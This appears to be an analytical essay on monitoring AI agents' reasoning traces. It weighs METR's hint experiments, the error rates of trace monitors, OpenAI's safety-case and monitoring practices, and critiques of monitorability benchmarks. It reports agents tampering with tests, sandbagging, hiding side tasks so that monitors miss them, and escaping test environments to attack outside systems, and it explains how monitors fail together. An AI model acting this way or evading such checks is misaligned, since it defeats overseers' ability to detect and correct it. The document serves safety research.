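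METR first repeated Anthropic's test on Claude Sonnet 3.7 and got the same results, within error. It then replaced the multiple-choice questions with mathematics problems whose answers were whole numbers, which made lucky guesses very unlikely. For each model, it kept only problems that the model had failed in all ten attempts. If the model then solved one of these problems when given a clue, METR could be fairly confident that it had used the clue.

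METR wrote 131 clues of varying difficulty. In one of the harder ones, a note attached to a code change gave the expected answer as the number of characters in a Latin phrase plus 4,002, so the model had to count 54 characters and add to get 4,056. To measure how much reasoning a clue required, METR asked each model to state the clue's answer immediately. It classed the clue as trivial if the model was almost always right, and as requiring a chain of thought if the model was right at most 1% of the time. All three clue types that METR copied from Anthropic were trivial for every model.

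METR also relaxed the standard for faithfulness. Anthropic had required the model to acknowledge the clue, but METR also accepted a trace that showed every major step of working the clue out, even if the model gave a false source for those steps. Suppose the clue is "7 + 8 × 2" and the model writes that it dreamed of multiplying 8 by 2, then later adds 7 and answers 23. The trace fails Anthropic's test because the dream is made up, but it passes METR's because the whole calculation is there.

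Under the relaxed standard, METR examined 21,272 runs with clues that required a chain of thought and found only three that were plausibly unfaithful. Even those three may have been honest solutions that METR had labelled wrongly. Under the strict standard, however, the models were not reliably faithful even on complex clues, because they showed their working but did not reliably say where it came from. Much of the disagreement between METR and the sceptics therefore comes from the different standards they apply to a trace.

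METR then tested whether a second model, OpenAI's o3, could detect clue use. It gave o3 the problem, the trace and the answer, but not the clue, and asked whether the first model had solved the problem honestly. The detector caught 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and wrongly flagged 3.8% of the honest ones, so a flag multiplied the odds of clue use by about 26. The catch rate was still about 99% on trivial clues, where the traces were often unfaithful. Professional testers spent 119 hours looking for prompts that would defeat the checks. They lowered faithfulness on easy clues but not on hard ones, and they never evaded the detector.

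### How far the reply goes

METR's results show that an unfaithful trace can still be useful, so the hint tests do not prove that trace monitoring fails.

The detector's success on easy clues may depend on the kind of task, though. METR used problems the model could not solve on its own for the runs with clues, and problems it could solve for the honest runs. In the runs with clues, the model often gave the right answer without properly deriving it, and a detector could pick up on the missing derivation. Emailing a customer list requires no derivation, so a detector could not rely on noticing that one is missing. METR also warns that the two sets of runs came from different prompts, whereas a real monitor has to tell good runs from bad ones among similar tasks.

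The models also tended to ignore the clues unless told to use them, so METR wrote a prompt that strongly urged them to. METR observes that the more aggressively one prompts for a behaviour, the more often it appears in the reasoning. An agent that misbehaves without being told to may reveal less in its reasoning. The testers used only prompts, and METR says its results can't show that the models are unable to conceal their reasoning.

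The detector's error rates were also much worse on new runs than on the runs used to develop it. False alarms rose from 0.05% of honest runs to 3.8%. METR had deliberately made the new runs more varied, which makes them a fair test of how a monitor would perform in real use. At the higher rate, a company with a million runs, a hundred of them bad, would catch 99 of the bad runs and raise about 38,000 false alarms, so about one flag in 385 would be genuine. Küsters's objection therefore applies even to a detector that looks excellent in an experiment.

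The experiment doesn't settle whether traces are redundant, because using a clue produces no separate action for a log to record. METR partly agrees with the sceptics, accepting that changes in capability, design or training could each make traces uninformative in future.

METR also concedes that simple misbehaviour may currently be undetectable in a trace, such as taking an applicant's race or sex into account when reviewing a CV, or behaving slightly differently in a test. It suggests making such behaviour harder, so that the model has to reason about it in writing. For instance, a model might lie without any written reasoning, but if investigators question two copies separately, the copies have to coordinate on the same lie. This could help in an inquiry, where there is time to ask questions. It would not help the stationery firm stop an email that its agent can send in a single step.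 To prevent that, the firm would do better to restrict which addresses the agent can email.

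## The view that weight should follow measured error rates

METR's detector multiplied the odds that a model had used a clue by about 26, but that figure comes from one detector, a few models and a set of mathematics problems, so it can't be used to predict whether a trace monitor would notice an agent emailing a customer list. Some evaluators conclude that no single weight applies to traces in general. On this view, a team has to measure how often its own monitor errs on the agent and the kind of misbehaviour that concern it, and use those error rates to decide how much a verdict should change its judgement.

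The other two views then become predictions about error rates. Researchers who trust traces on hard tasks expect a monitor to miss very little on those tasks. Sceptics expect it to miss a lot of simple misbehaviour, or to catch little beyond what the logs would show anyway. Each side could be right about some agents and wrong about others.

METR holds a modest version of the view. In a January 2026 post about an experiment with monitors, it wrote that measured performance could inform "how much, and what kind of, monitoring is needed" to use a powerful agent safely. OpenAI writes in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that effective monitoring depends on how monitorable a model is, and that it therefore evaluates this during training and before deployment. Neither organisation claims that error rates should be the only basis for trust, a stricter view that owes more to probability theory than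 to either of them.

### From error rates to odds

Suppose a team runs an agent N times. If p is the base rate, c the catch rate and f the false-alarm rate, the monitor flags pcN bad runs and (1 − p)fN harmless ones. Dividing the number of bad runs by the number of harmless ones gives the odds that a flagged run is bad:

odds after a flag = p / (1 − p) × c / f

The fraction p / (1 − p) is the odds that a run is bad before the monitor checks it, so a flag multiplies those odds by c / f. The monitor leaves (1 − c)pN bad runs and (1 − f)(1 − p)N harmless runs unflagged, so a clean verdict multiplies the odds by (1 − c) / (1 − f).

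The stationery firm's monitor has a catch rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. A flag multiplies the odds of tampering by 0.80 / 0.05 = 16, and a clean verdict multiplies them by 0.20 / 0.95, or about 0.21. Suppose the firm gives its agent a batch of very frustrating repairs, and the agent tampers with the tests in one run out of ten, so the odds start at 1 to 9. A flag raises them to 16 to 9, a probability of 64%, and a clean verdict lowers the probability to 2.3%. In everyday work the agent might tamper in only one run out of a thousand, in which case a flag raises the probability to just 1.6%.

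| Base rate | Probability after a flag | Probability after a clean verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 64% | 2.3% |
| 2% | 25% | 0.43% |
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 0.02% |

The monitor has the same error rates in every row. In 100,000 everyday runs, it would catch 80 of the 100 bad ones but also flag 4,995 harmless ones.

The false-alarm rate, f, limits how much a flag can raise the odds that a run is bad. Even if a monitor caught every bad run, a flag would multiply those odds by only 1 / f, which is 20 when f is 5%. If one run in a thousand is bad, the firm would have to cut the false-alarm rate to about 0.1% or lower for a flag to be more likely right than wrong. Improving the catch rate mostly strengthens clean verdicts. With f at 5%, raising the catch rate from 80% to 98% would increase the factor for a flag only from 16 to 19.6, but would reduce the factor for a clean verdict from 0.21 to 0.021.

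The combined score in *Monitoring Monitorability* does not show this difference, because it ranks the firm's monitor equal to the earlier alternative (95% caught, 20% false alarms). A flag from that alternative multiplies the odds by only 4.75, and a clean verdict by 0.06. The firm's monitor is the better choice for a team that mainly wants to know which alarms to believe, while the alternative is better for a team that wants to rely on clean verdicts.

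A flag that is probably false can still justify stopping an agent. At the everyday base rate, the firm gets about 62 false alarms for each genuine one, so stopping at every flag is worthwhile if a missed case does more harm than 62 unnecessary stops. OpenAI accepts many false alarms under its rule for serious alerts. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), when the company's monitors report a likely violation of a critical security boundary, OpenAI expects its staff to pause the activity unless they can determine within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

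### Admissions and clean traces

A trace monitor may flag a run because the agent wrote down a plan to break a rule, or because some of the wording looked odd. A team that records both simply as flags throws away information. Suppose the firm separates them and gets these invented figures:

| What the monitor found | Share of bad runs | Share of harmless runs | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| An explicit plan to break a rule | 40% | 0.2% | 200 |
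| Odd but unclear wording | 40% | 4.8% | 8.3 |
| Nothing suspicious | 20% | 95% | 0.21 |

Together, the flags still have a catch rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. But if one run in a thousand is bad, an explicit plan raises the probability that a run is bad to 17%, while odd wording raises it to only 0.8%.

Admissions deserve more weight than silence because honest agents seldom write them. An honest agent has little reason to write that it will put the wrong number in a test file, but a misbehaving agent's trace can lack such a statement for many reasons, such as the edit taking no thought or a summary dropping the sentence. A clean trace would have to divide the odds by 200 to lower them as much as the firm's explicit plans raise them, which would require the monitor to miss no more than about 0.5% of bad runs.

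Admissions sometimes turn up in harmless runs. The agent might consider changing a test's expected value, then decide against it because the developer said to leave the tests alone. It might plan an embezzlement in the voice of a fictional bookkeeper because the firm asked for a fraud-awareness exercise. It might also misread its instructions and announce that it is about to open a forbidden folder when nobody has forbidden it. In each case, a monitor that looked only for incriminating sentences would raise a false alarm, and checking the task and the actions would usually correct it.

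The rejected idea is harder to classify than the other two. The commentator Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, wants developers to count an intention or an attempt as an incident even if the model abandons it for strategic reasons. An agent that drops a plan because the developer forbade it has behaved well, but one that drops it because somebody might notice has not, even though their recorded actions could be identical. A team has to decide which runs count as bad before it measures anything, because flagging an abandoned plan raises the catch rate if that run counts as bad and the false-alarm rate if it doesn't.

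### Verdicts that share errors

Most teams that have a trace also have a record of the agent's actions. The weight of the trace is then whatever it adds to that record. If A is the verdict of an action-only monitor and T the verdict of a trace monitor, the two together multiply the odds by

P(A | bad) / P(A | harmless) × P(T | A, bad) / P(T | A, harmless)

where P(A | bad) is the probability of verdict A in a bad run. The fraction with T in it is the trace's contribution. It compares how often the trace monitor reaches its verdict in bad and in harmless runs on which the action-only monitor has already reached verdict A.

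The trace's factor is 1 for the emailed customer list, because the mail server records the email anyway, but it could be large for the hidden £40,000 shortfall.

Multiplying the separately measured results of two monitors is correct only if the monitors err independently. If they do, and both have the firm's error rates, two flags multiply the odds by 16 × 16 = 256 and raise a probability of one in a thousand to 20%. But suppose the same runs tend to mislead both monitors. Out of 1,000 bad runs, each monitor flags 800, and both flag 760 of the same runs. Out of 1,000 harmless runs, each flags 50, and both flag 40 of the same runs. Two flags then multiply the odds by 0.76 / 0.04 = 19, which raises the probability to only 1.9%. The second flag multiplies the odds by about 1.2.

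Agreement between monitors on a clean verdict is just as easy to overrate. Two independent clean verdicts would multiply the odds by 0.04, but with these shared errors the factor is 0.17, only slightly lower than the 0.21 from one monitor.

Monitors are likely to share errors when they are similar language models reading the same run, because they may accept the same innocent explanation. In one run of METR's experiment, an agent made a hidden side task look like part of its assigned work, and every monitor gave the run a low suspicion score. A team that counted each low score as separate evidence would have become very confident, wrongly, that the agent had done only its assigned work. METR thinks such runs are fairly rare.

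A team can avoid the multiplication by testing a single monitor on all the evidence, with and without the trace. When METR did this with GPT-5 as the agent, adding the trace raised the average catch rate from 52% to 80% at a false-alarm rate of 5%. On those averages, the factor for a flag rises from about 10 to 16, and the factor for a clean verdict falls from about 0.5 to 0.21.

Monitors that read different kinds of evidence should be less likely to fail together. In OpenAI's expanded monitoring system, probes first read a model's internal activity, and then a reviewer model reads that model's reasoning and tool use. OpenAI says that layers of protection reduce its dependence on any single safeguard. The size of that reduction depends on how often the layers miss the same runs, which OpenAI can learn only by counting joint errors.

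### What OpenAI asks of monitoring

Error rates are most useful to a decision-maker as part of a larger argument. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as a structured argument that a system is safe enough to deploy in a particular setting, and says the argument should be able to withstand challenge. Safety cases come from safety-critical industries. A safety case for an AI agent might include the claim that a monitor would detect sabotage in time for somebody to stop it, and a measured catch rate would be evidence for that claim.

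OpenAI proposed bringing the practice into model training in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, a post of 29 September 2026. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning and leave out both internal and external deployment. OpenAI asks for live monitoring with high recall (a high catch rate). It also wants urgent alerts to reach a person on call and pause the affected run before it does harm. ITHome's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report, adds that a run should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges such an alert in time. Several senior managers should review the safety case before training starts, and each should be able to veto the run.

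High recall alone gives a flag no weight. A monitor that flagged every run would have perfect recall, but its flags would leave the odds unchanged. OpenAI's emphasis on recall is still reasonable for training, where a missed escape could do far more damage than an unnecessary pause.

Some of the other guidelines protect the evidence that monitors and investigators depend on. OpenAI wants developers to store transcripts where nobody can overwrite them, so that investigators can rely on them later. It also wants a model's chain of thought hidden from automated graders, which guards against the training pressure that Baker and colleagues studied. The guidelines also ask developers to track how often models recognise that they are being tested, and to set a rate at which further progress would be blocked.

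OpenAI does not claim that all this already proves safety. It calls safety cases "an aspirational north star" and acknowledges that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power will be difficult, because each new level of capability brings new complexity. Mowshowitz thinks that carrying out the full list would put developers far ahead of current practice but still would not make a sufficient safety case for a very advanced AI. He also distrusts the method of listing risks one by one. By November 2026, OpenAI was describing safety cases as a process it had introduced.

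Outsiders are due to check part of the argument. That month OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors, whose work is meant to complement its safety cases. Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that one of them, Apollo Research, will send a team of six to work inside the company for four months. Apollo will assess whether OpenAI's models could covertly work against the company's intentions, and one of the four claims it will examine is that the reasoning behind such subversion would be detectable. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information from its reports, but not findings that are merely unfavourable.

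### Staged and real misbehaviour

The main objection to the measurement view is that catch rates usually come from staged violations, and real ones, which may be very rare, could look quite different. METR concedes that agents tried interesting ways of hiding the side task in only a small minority of its runs, and that its results may not generalise to agents that hide their actions more consistently.

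A real case may also be of a kind that nobody thought to stage in a test. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long-running tasks that the company gave to some of its staff. OpenAI paused access after the model failed in ways that the existing pre-deployment evaluations had not captured.

Evaluation awareness could widen the gap between staged and real cases. RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ* (2026), a Russian-language news report, describes an OpenAI study of models prone to metagaming, which roughly means reasoning about how somebody will judge them. These models followed warnings more often in real work than in similar test cases. That difference was reassuring, but it shows that behaviour in a test can be a poor estimate of behaviour in use. A difference could be more dangerous in a model like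 the one Anthropic imagined for some hypothetical safety cases, whose developers could not rule out that it could undermine monitoring. Such a model might be easy to catch in staged runs but much harder to catch in real ones.

The objection weakens clean verdicts more than flags. Suppose the firm's monitor catches 80% of staged tampering but only 40% of real tampering. The factor for a flag falls from 16 to 8, so at a base rate of 10% a flagged run has a 47% chance of being bad instead of 64%. The factor for a clean verdict rises from 0.21 to 0.63, so the chance that an unflagged run is bad rises from 2.3% to 6.6%. A clean verdict loses most of the reassurance it gave, but a flag is still well worth investigating. The false-alarm rate is less of a problem because the firm can measure it on ordinary traffic, where nearly all runs are harmless.

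Supporters of measurement reply that a team can include real cases in its tests. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists four ways the company tests its monitors, which are recorded incidents, simulated attacks, audits of internal traffic and red-teaming, in which testers try to defeat the system. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI replayed the July attack on Hugging Face through its new monitors. In the replay, the monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their test environment, more than 30 hours before the agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. In September, when a model in training reached the live internet, the monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

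These results are encouraging, but OpenAI expanded its monitoring after the Hugging Face attack, so the replay tested the system on a case its designers already knew about. The September alert is better evidence because it concerned a new incident. Even so, a monitor that missed half of all such incidents would have a one-in-four chance of catching two in a row.

OpenAI also looks for misses in its ordinary traffic. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, it further reviews a random 5% of the activity that passes the first layer of monitoring. This requires no staging, but it finds few misses when misbehaviour is rare. In 100,000 everyday runs, the stationery firm's monitor would miss 20 bad runs and leave about 95,000 runs unflagged. A 5% sample of the unflagged runs would contain about 4,700 runs. On average only one of these would be bad, and the reviewer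 would still have to recognise it.

No single method removes the difficulty. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes a combination of fixed tests, monitoring during training and deployment, and audits that try to provoke bad behaviour. As RBC-Ukraine notes, such audits do not show how often the problems they uncover occur in real use. Monitoring real use can show how often misbehaviour occurs, but only the misbehaviour that the monitors detect.

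Supporters can also point out that evaluators who don't measure error rates still choose a weight, but without testing it. Ignoring a clean trace amounts to multiplying the odds of misbehaviour by 1, and finding it very reassuring amounts to multiplying them by a number close to zero. If nobody has staged or recorded a particular kind of misbehaviour, there is no catch rate to use, and a cautious team would let a clean trace leave the odds unchanged. The team could still give weight to an explicit admission, because it can measure how rarely harmless runs contain one without having seen the misbehaviour.

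## Whether existing tests measure what a monitor can detect

A team that has not measured its own monitor may use a published score instead. OpenAI calls monitorability a core pillar of its safety cases, so these scores could soon affect whether a training run goes ahead. Researchers disagree about how much to trust them.

The tests at the centre of the dispute come from *Monitoring Monitorability*, a paper by Melody Guan and colleagues at OpenAI that appeared in December 2025 and at ICML, a machine-learning conference, in 2026. By OpenAI's count, the suite has 13 evaluations across 24 environments. To grade a monitor, researchers need to know the correct verdict on each run, which can be hard to establish. They can tell from a log whether an agent edited a test file, but not whether a remark in the prompt changed the agent's decision. The paper describes three types of test, called intervention,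 process and outcome-property tests, which establish the correct verdict in different ways.

### How each test establishes the correct verdict

An intervention test works like the hint tests described earlier, except that researchers run each problem many times with and without the change to the prompt, and a monitor has to find signs in the trace that the change influenced the model. In one of the suite's more natural versions, the model diagnoses a patient from case notes, and the change adds the patient's own opinion of what is wrong. The researchers tell the monitor in every run that the model received the added text, even when it did not, so the monitor's instructions are the same in both conditions and only the model's output differs.

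Of the three types, only this one examines why a model behaved as it did, but at best it shows how openly a model reports the influences on its answer. A model could readily report that a patient's opinion influenced its answer and still not mention a plan to sabotage a codebase.

A process test uses a problem that has only a few routes to the answer. In one question, the model has to work out the speed of a muon, an unstable particle, from its average lifetime and the 1,000 metres it travels in a laboratory before it decays. Physicists listed three valid routes, each relying on particular results from relativity. A model that gets the right answer almost certainly took one of them, so the monitor should be able to find that route in the trace.

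The test can't measure false alarms. A model that gives a wrong answer may have followed a valid route and then made an arithmetic mistake, so the test has no runs in which the monitor should clearly find nothing. The paper sets the false-alarm rate to zero. A clever model could also find a fourth route that the experts had missed, and its trace would then wrongly look opaque.

An outcome-property test uses behaviour that researchers can confirm from the run's result. In the main example, the model receives a coding task that is impossible as specified. If all the tests pass anyway, the model must have cheated, much as the stationery agent did. Other outcome-property tests give the model a secret harmful task alongside an ordinary one. Others ask about a chart after removing the image, to see whether the model pretends to have read it.

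These tests come closest to a monitor's real job and supply both bad and harmless runs, but their labelling is weak. When a model attempted the harmful task and failed, the run was originally labelled harmless, so a monitor that flagged the attempt was scored as raising a false alarm. The OpenAI researchers removed some of these runs. They also looked for bad runs that the monitor had missed. Except in the tests with missing information or broken tools, they found only runs that seemed mislabelled.

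The paper includes tests without any misbehaviour because better-behaved models may misbehave too rarely to test. The researchers hope that these neutral tests will still give some indication of how well a monitor would do, and they report correlations on current models that give this hope some support.

### Scoring a hint that works only some of the time

Suppose a model answers a multiple-choice question 100 times without a hint and chooses B in 30 runs. In another 100 runs with a hint that points to B, it chooses B 60 times. The difference of 30 percentage points is the total effect of the hint. At most about 30 of the 60 B answers would have occurred without the hint, so the hint caused at least half of them. The share could be higher if the hint also led the model away from B in a few runs, because it must then have changed more than 30 other answers to B.

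Nobody can tell which 30 answers these are. If a trace arrives at B and never mentions the hint, the model may have left out a real influence, or it may have been going to choose B regardless. The researchers therefore can't mark the monitor right or wrong on a single run. They look at all the B answers together and ask whether the monitor flagged at least as many as the hint must have caused:

catch rate = share of B answers flagged / minimum share due to the hint

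The result is capped at 1. A monitor that flagged 24 of the 60 answers would have a catch rate of 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.80, and one that flagged 30 or more would have a catch rate of 1.

*Learning to Be Monitored* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that this scoring gives only an upper limit on the share of hint-caused answers that the monitor catches, and derives a lower limit. Suppose the monitor flags 36 of the 60 B answers, and the hint caused 30 of the 60. The other 30 answers can account for at most 30 flags, so at least 6 flags must fall on hint-caused answers. The true catch rate is therefore between 20% and 100%, but the published score would be 100%. Fu and colleagues note that OpenAI researchers published equivalent limits in October 2026.

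The true rate is unlikely to be at the bottom of that range, because a monitor would have to be systematically wrong to flag mostly the answers that the hint did not cause. But choosing the upper or lower limit can reverse a finding. Fu and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, to be more open about what influenced it. On one set of logic problems, its overall score rose by 12 points with the upper limit and fell by 6 with the lower one.

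The limits get closer together as the behaviour becomes rarer without the hint. If the model never chose B without the hint, every B answer would be due to it, and researchers could grade the monitor on each run. *Monitoring Monitorability* therefore recommends open-ended questions, which are similar to METR's problems with whole-number answers.

### What the combined score leaves out

The paper's combined score, g-mean², is again catch rate × (1 − false-alarm rate). A monitor that flags runs by coin flip scores 0.25, and one that flags everything scores 0. In intervention tests, a harmless run is either one without the hint or one in which the model saw the hint but did not give the hinted answer. The paper takes the geometric mean of the monitor's results on these two kinds of run, so that good results on one don't mask poor results on the other.

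G-mean² is useful for comparing models because it doesn't depend on how often the agent misbehaves. F1, a more common score, does, because it combines the catch rate with the share of flags that are correct. If the stationery firm's agent tampered with tests in 0.1% of runs instead of 10%, the monitor's F1 would fall from 0.71 to 0.03, while its g-mean² would stay at 0.76. Judged by F1, a developer that made its agent better behaved would appear to have made it much harder to monitor.

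It is less useful for deciding how much weight a verdict should carry. The first two rows below are the firm's monitor and the alternative from the earlier comparison. The other two show that the score changes little when false alarms become much rarer.

| Catch rate | False-alarm rate | g-mean² | Factor by which a flag multiplies the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5% | 0.76 | 16 |
| 95% | 20% | 0.76 | 4.75 |
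| 80% | 1% | 0.79 | 80 |
| 80% | 0.1% | 0.80 | 800 |

Calculating these factors requires the two error rates separately, but the false-alarm rates in the paper may not apply to ordinary work. The monitors' thresholds were not set on everyday traffic, where the paper predicts fewer false alarms. Some later reports provide even less information. The GPT-6 Astra system card, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, measures how monitorable the trace is by the catch rate of a monitor that sees the prompts and the chain of thought.

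### How many questions survive the filter

An intervention question is useless if the hint has almost no effect. If a hint raised the rate of answer B from 30% to 31%, only one in 31 B answers would have to be due to the hint, and a monitor could get a perfect catch rate by flagging only that share of them. *Monitoring Monitorability* kept every question on which the target behaviour became more common with the intervention. Chance alone produces such a rise on about half of the questions where the intervention does nothing.

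OpenAI changed the method in April 2026, when it released part of the suite. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains that the model now answers each question 30 times with the intervention and 30 times without. The researchers use 18 runs of each kind to decide whether the effect is clearly larger than chance would produce, and compute the score from the other 12 of each. If they used the same runs for both steps, questions that passed by luck would distort the score with exaggerated effects. Another developer that uses the released tests adopted a two-stage filter for the same reason (*Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026).

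The new filter corrected a result in the original paper. During one large training run, monitorability had seemed to fall on a test of sandbagging, which means giving wrong answers on purpose to appear less capable. With the filter, fewer than 10% of the questions qualified later in training, which is below OpenAI's minimum for reporting a score. The model had apparently stopped sandbagging on most questions, so the monitor had little to detect. The earlier decline was noise, not a sign that the model was learning to conceal its intentions.

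In August 2026, outside researchers published a critique after running the released tests themselves. They ran the hint test on three sizes of DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model. On average, 19% to 24% of the 90 problems from AIME, a mathematics exam, showed a large enough effect to qualify. The figure was 16% to 17% for GPQA, a set of 445 difficult science questions, and 3% to 5% for 500 problems from the MATH benchmark. An AIME score would therefore be based on about 20 problems, and the MATH scores would not be reported under OpenAI's rule.

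The April release does not answer this objection. The critics also separated the runs used to select questions from those used to score them, and their low numbers show the drawback of doing so. The question in the example above has a true effect of 30 points, but with 18 runs of each kind the filter would require an observed rise of about 31, so it would reject this good question about half the time. More runs would let many such questions pass, but would cost more.

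More runs would not solve the critics' other problem, which is that a hint that changes one model's answer may not change another's. Two models' scores on AIME can therefore be based on largely different problems. Fu and colleagues avoid this when they compare a model before and after training by including only the questions that qualify both times. That works well for two versions of one model, but few questions might qualify for all of a dozen unrelated models.

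### Impossible tasks that had solutions

The critics also examined the outcome-property tests, which they consider the most informative about misbehaviour. In the impossible coding tasks, the test designers require a program far shorter or faster than a reference solution, and they count any program that passes all the tests as cheating.

One task allowed 96 characters, but its reference solution was 1,317 characters long, with long variable names and plenty of spacing. A program written without regard for readability could be much shorter, and an open model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, wrote a working one in 93 characters. The test labels this honest program a cheat, so a monitor that correctly judged it honest would be marked down for missing a cheat.

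Stricter limits cause a different problem, because it can be unclear whether the model cheated. Another task set a limit of 20 characters, although the reference solution had 456. The model treated the limit as a typo, changed it to 2,000 in the test file, and wrote a program that met the new limit. The critics were inclined to call this cheating, but found some of the model's justifications fairly convincing. Ideally, the model would have reported the problem and asked what to do, but the test does not allow this.

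The model passed all the tests in 72 of the critics' 750 runs, and one of the critics sorted those 72 by hand. Where the task set a time limit and forbade cheating, all 14 passing runs contained genuine solutions. On the tasks that limited the program's length, the critics first counted every pass as a cheat. When they instead counted only cheats without a good excuse, the monitor's score rose by about 17 points.

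These small numbers come from one model, which also served as the monitor, and a different model might find honest solutions more or less often. On the length tasks, the faulty labels made the monitor look worse than it was, so the critique gives no reason to think that OpenAI's scores on such tests are generally too high. However, it does show that a difference of a few points between two models could come entirely from the labels.

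### MonitorBench and BonaFide

Other researchers have built tests that avoid some of these problems. MonitorBench, which Han Wang and colleagues published in 2026, covers a broader range of tasks and includes all three approaches. In its intervention tasks, the prompt contains a decisive piece of information, such as the user's guess at the answer or an extra condition that the answer must satisfy. The monitor has to say whether the trace shows the model relying on that information. The benchmark also has stress tests, in which the prompt asks the model to keep the information out of its trace.

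*On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang, 2026) uses eight of the benchmark's tasks and describes its scoring. The score is the same capped catch rate that OpenAI uses for interventions, but without a term for false alarms. It can show whether one model's written reasoning reveals more than another's when the same monitor reads both, but not whether the monitor is good.

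Noise is a concern here too. Wang and colleagues ran each question four times with the added information and four times without it, and kept the question if the model did better with the information. If a model solved a question half the time with or without the information, it would still do better with the information in 36% of such experiments by chance.

Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, a small open model, averaged 72%, but its scores varied widely by task. It scored almost 100% on legal judgements, where the added condition was part of the problem, but 28% on safety questions, where the user had merely guessed the right answer. This is roughly what we would expect from the necessity argument, since applying a condition takes more reasoning than accepting a guess.

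BonaFide, by Gur-Arieh and colleagues (2026), covers less but has more reliable labels. One part uses misleading hints that point to a wrong answer. The paper reports that models give this answer only 0.9% of the time without the hint, so when it appears with the hint, the hint is almost certainly the cause. Suppose the hint produces that answer in 30% of runs and a monitor flags 60% of those. The method of Fu and colleagues then puts the true catch rate between 59% and 62%, compared with 20% to 100% for the same share of flags on the multiple-choice question.

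*Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026) uses 1,016 of these traces from ten models. A trace counts as faithful if it acknowledges the hint, and as unfaithful if it leaves the hint out or invents another source for the answer. By this standard, 87.5% were unfaithful. The set contains only traces in which the model followed a misleading hint, so this figure does not estimate how often models conceal things in general. Simple accuracy is also useless for testing a detector on this set, because a detector that called every trace unfaithful would be right 87.5% of the time.

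Another part of BonaFide is a process test that needs no human experts. For example, a model has to work out how many steps a simple arithmetic rule takes to turn 22 into 1. The rule determines every number in the sequence (22, 11, 34, 17 and so on), so a computer can generate as many of these problems as needed, along with the steps that the trace should contain.

Even when labels are firm, people can disagree about what they mean. METR's relaxed standard would accept some traces that BonaFide marks as unfaithful for inventing a source. *FaithCoT-Bench* instead relies on experts to label each trace. The experts can judge whether the written steps support the answer, but they cannot see what the network computed, so their labels may be less reliable than BonaFide's on traces that read well but are wrong.

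### When the judge changes the score

Even when researchers know that a hint changed a model's answer, they still have to determine whether the trace acknowledges the hint, and the result depends on the method they use. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) compares three methods on 10,276 traces from 12 open models, all from runs in which the model had switched to the hinted answer. A program that searched for phrases such as "the professor suggested" classified 74.4% of the traces as faithful. The figure rose to 82.6% when a panel of three language models reviewed the traces that the program had not matched. Claude Sonnet 4, which judged all the traces on its own, classified 69.7% as faithful.

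The gap was widest for hints that appealed to somebody's opinion. The program and panel together found 97.3% of those traces faithful, against 53.9% for Claude. They accepted a trace that Claude rejected in 883 cases, and the reverse happened in only 2. Young attributes the gap to different standards. A trace can mention the professor's opinion and then give independent reasons for the answer. The phrase search counts the mention, while Claude was supposed to judge whether the answer depended on the opinion.

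The models' rankings also changed. Qwen3.5-27B was the most faithful of the 12 models according to the program and panel, but seventh according to Claude. A developer choosing between two models could have picked a different one depending on which ranking they used.

For hints about how a program would grade the answer, which are closer to real cheating, the two methods' overall figures were only 3 points apart. The methods still disagreed on 543 of the 2,829 traces with these hints, or 19%, but the disagreements mostly cancelled out in the total. The similar totals are therefore of little help to a team that has to act on a single trace.

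Young does not claim that any of the three methods is correct, and the data could not show that one is. *Lie to Me* (2026), the larger study that the traces come from, checked its classifiers against each other, not against human labels. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* recommends adding tests that do not depend on a judge's reading of the words, such as corrupting part of the trace to see whether the answer changes.

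Monitorability scores vary in the same way. Fu and colleagues scored the same Qwen3.5-4B traces at 60 with one monitor and 76 with another. This variation is less of a problem than it would be for a faithfulness score, because monitorability depends on the monitor by definition. But a team using a weaker monitor than the one in the published test should expect a worse result.

### What would settle the dispute

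Part of the disagreement would go away if people stated which claim a score was meant to support. Intervention and process tests give fair evidence about whether a model discloses what shaped its answer. The critics accept this but object to treating the results as evidence that a monitor would notice an agent attacking computers. Nobody has yet shown how well such disclosure predicts detection by a monitor outside tests.

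Researchers could check whether the published tests predict how well monitors catch real incidents by ranking several combinations of model and monitor on those tests, then ranking them again by how many real incidents each one catches. If the two rankings agreed, the complaint that hints are artificial would be much weaker, but if they differed, teams would have little reason to consult the published scores on misbehaviour.

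The comparison needs a shared set of real incidents, which is what the August critics most want. They suppose that AI companies have already collected many, but doubt that the companies will publish them, since the records contain proprietary material and could bring bad publicity. They propose instead a public database to which users submit runs, though somebody would have to verify the submissions. Some collections of incident reports are already public, and *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) links to two of them. Testing a monitor would require the complete trace and actions of each run, not just a written report, as well as harmless runs from similar work to measure false alarms.

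It would also have to be fairly large. If a monitor caught 16 incidents out of 20, its true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 94%. Known incidents are those that somebody noticed, often with a monitor's help, so a catch rate measured on them will probably be too high. Incidents that came to light in other ways, such as through a complaint from the owner of an attacked computer, would be especially valuable.

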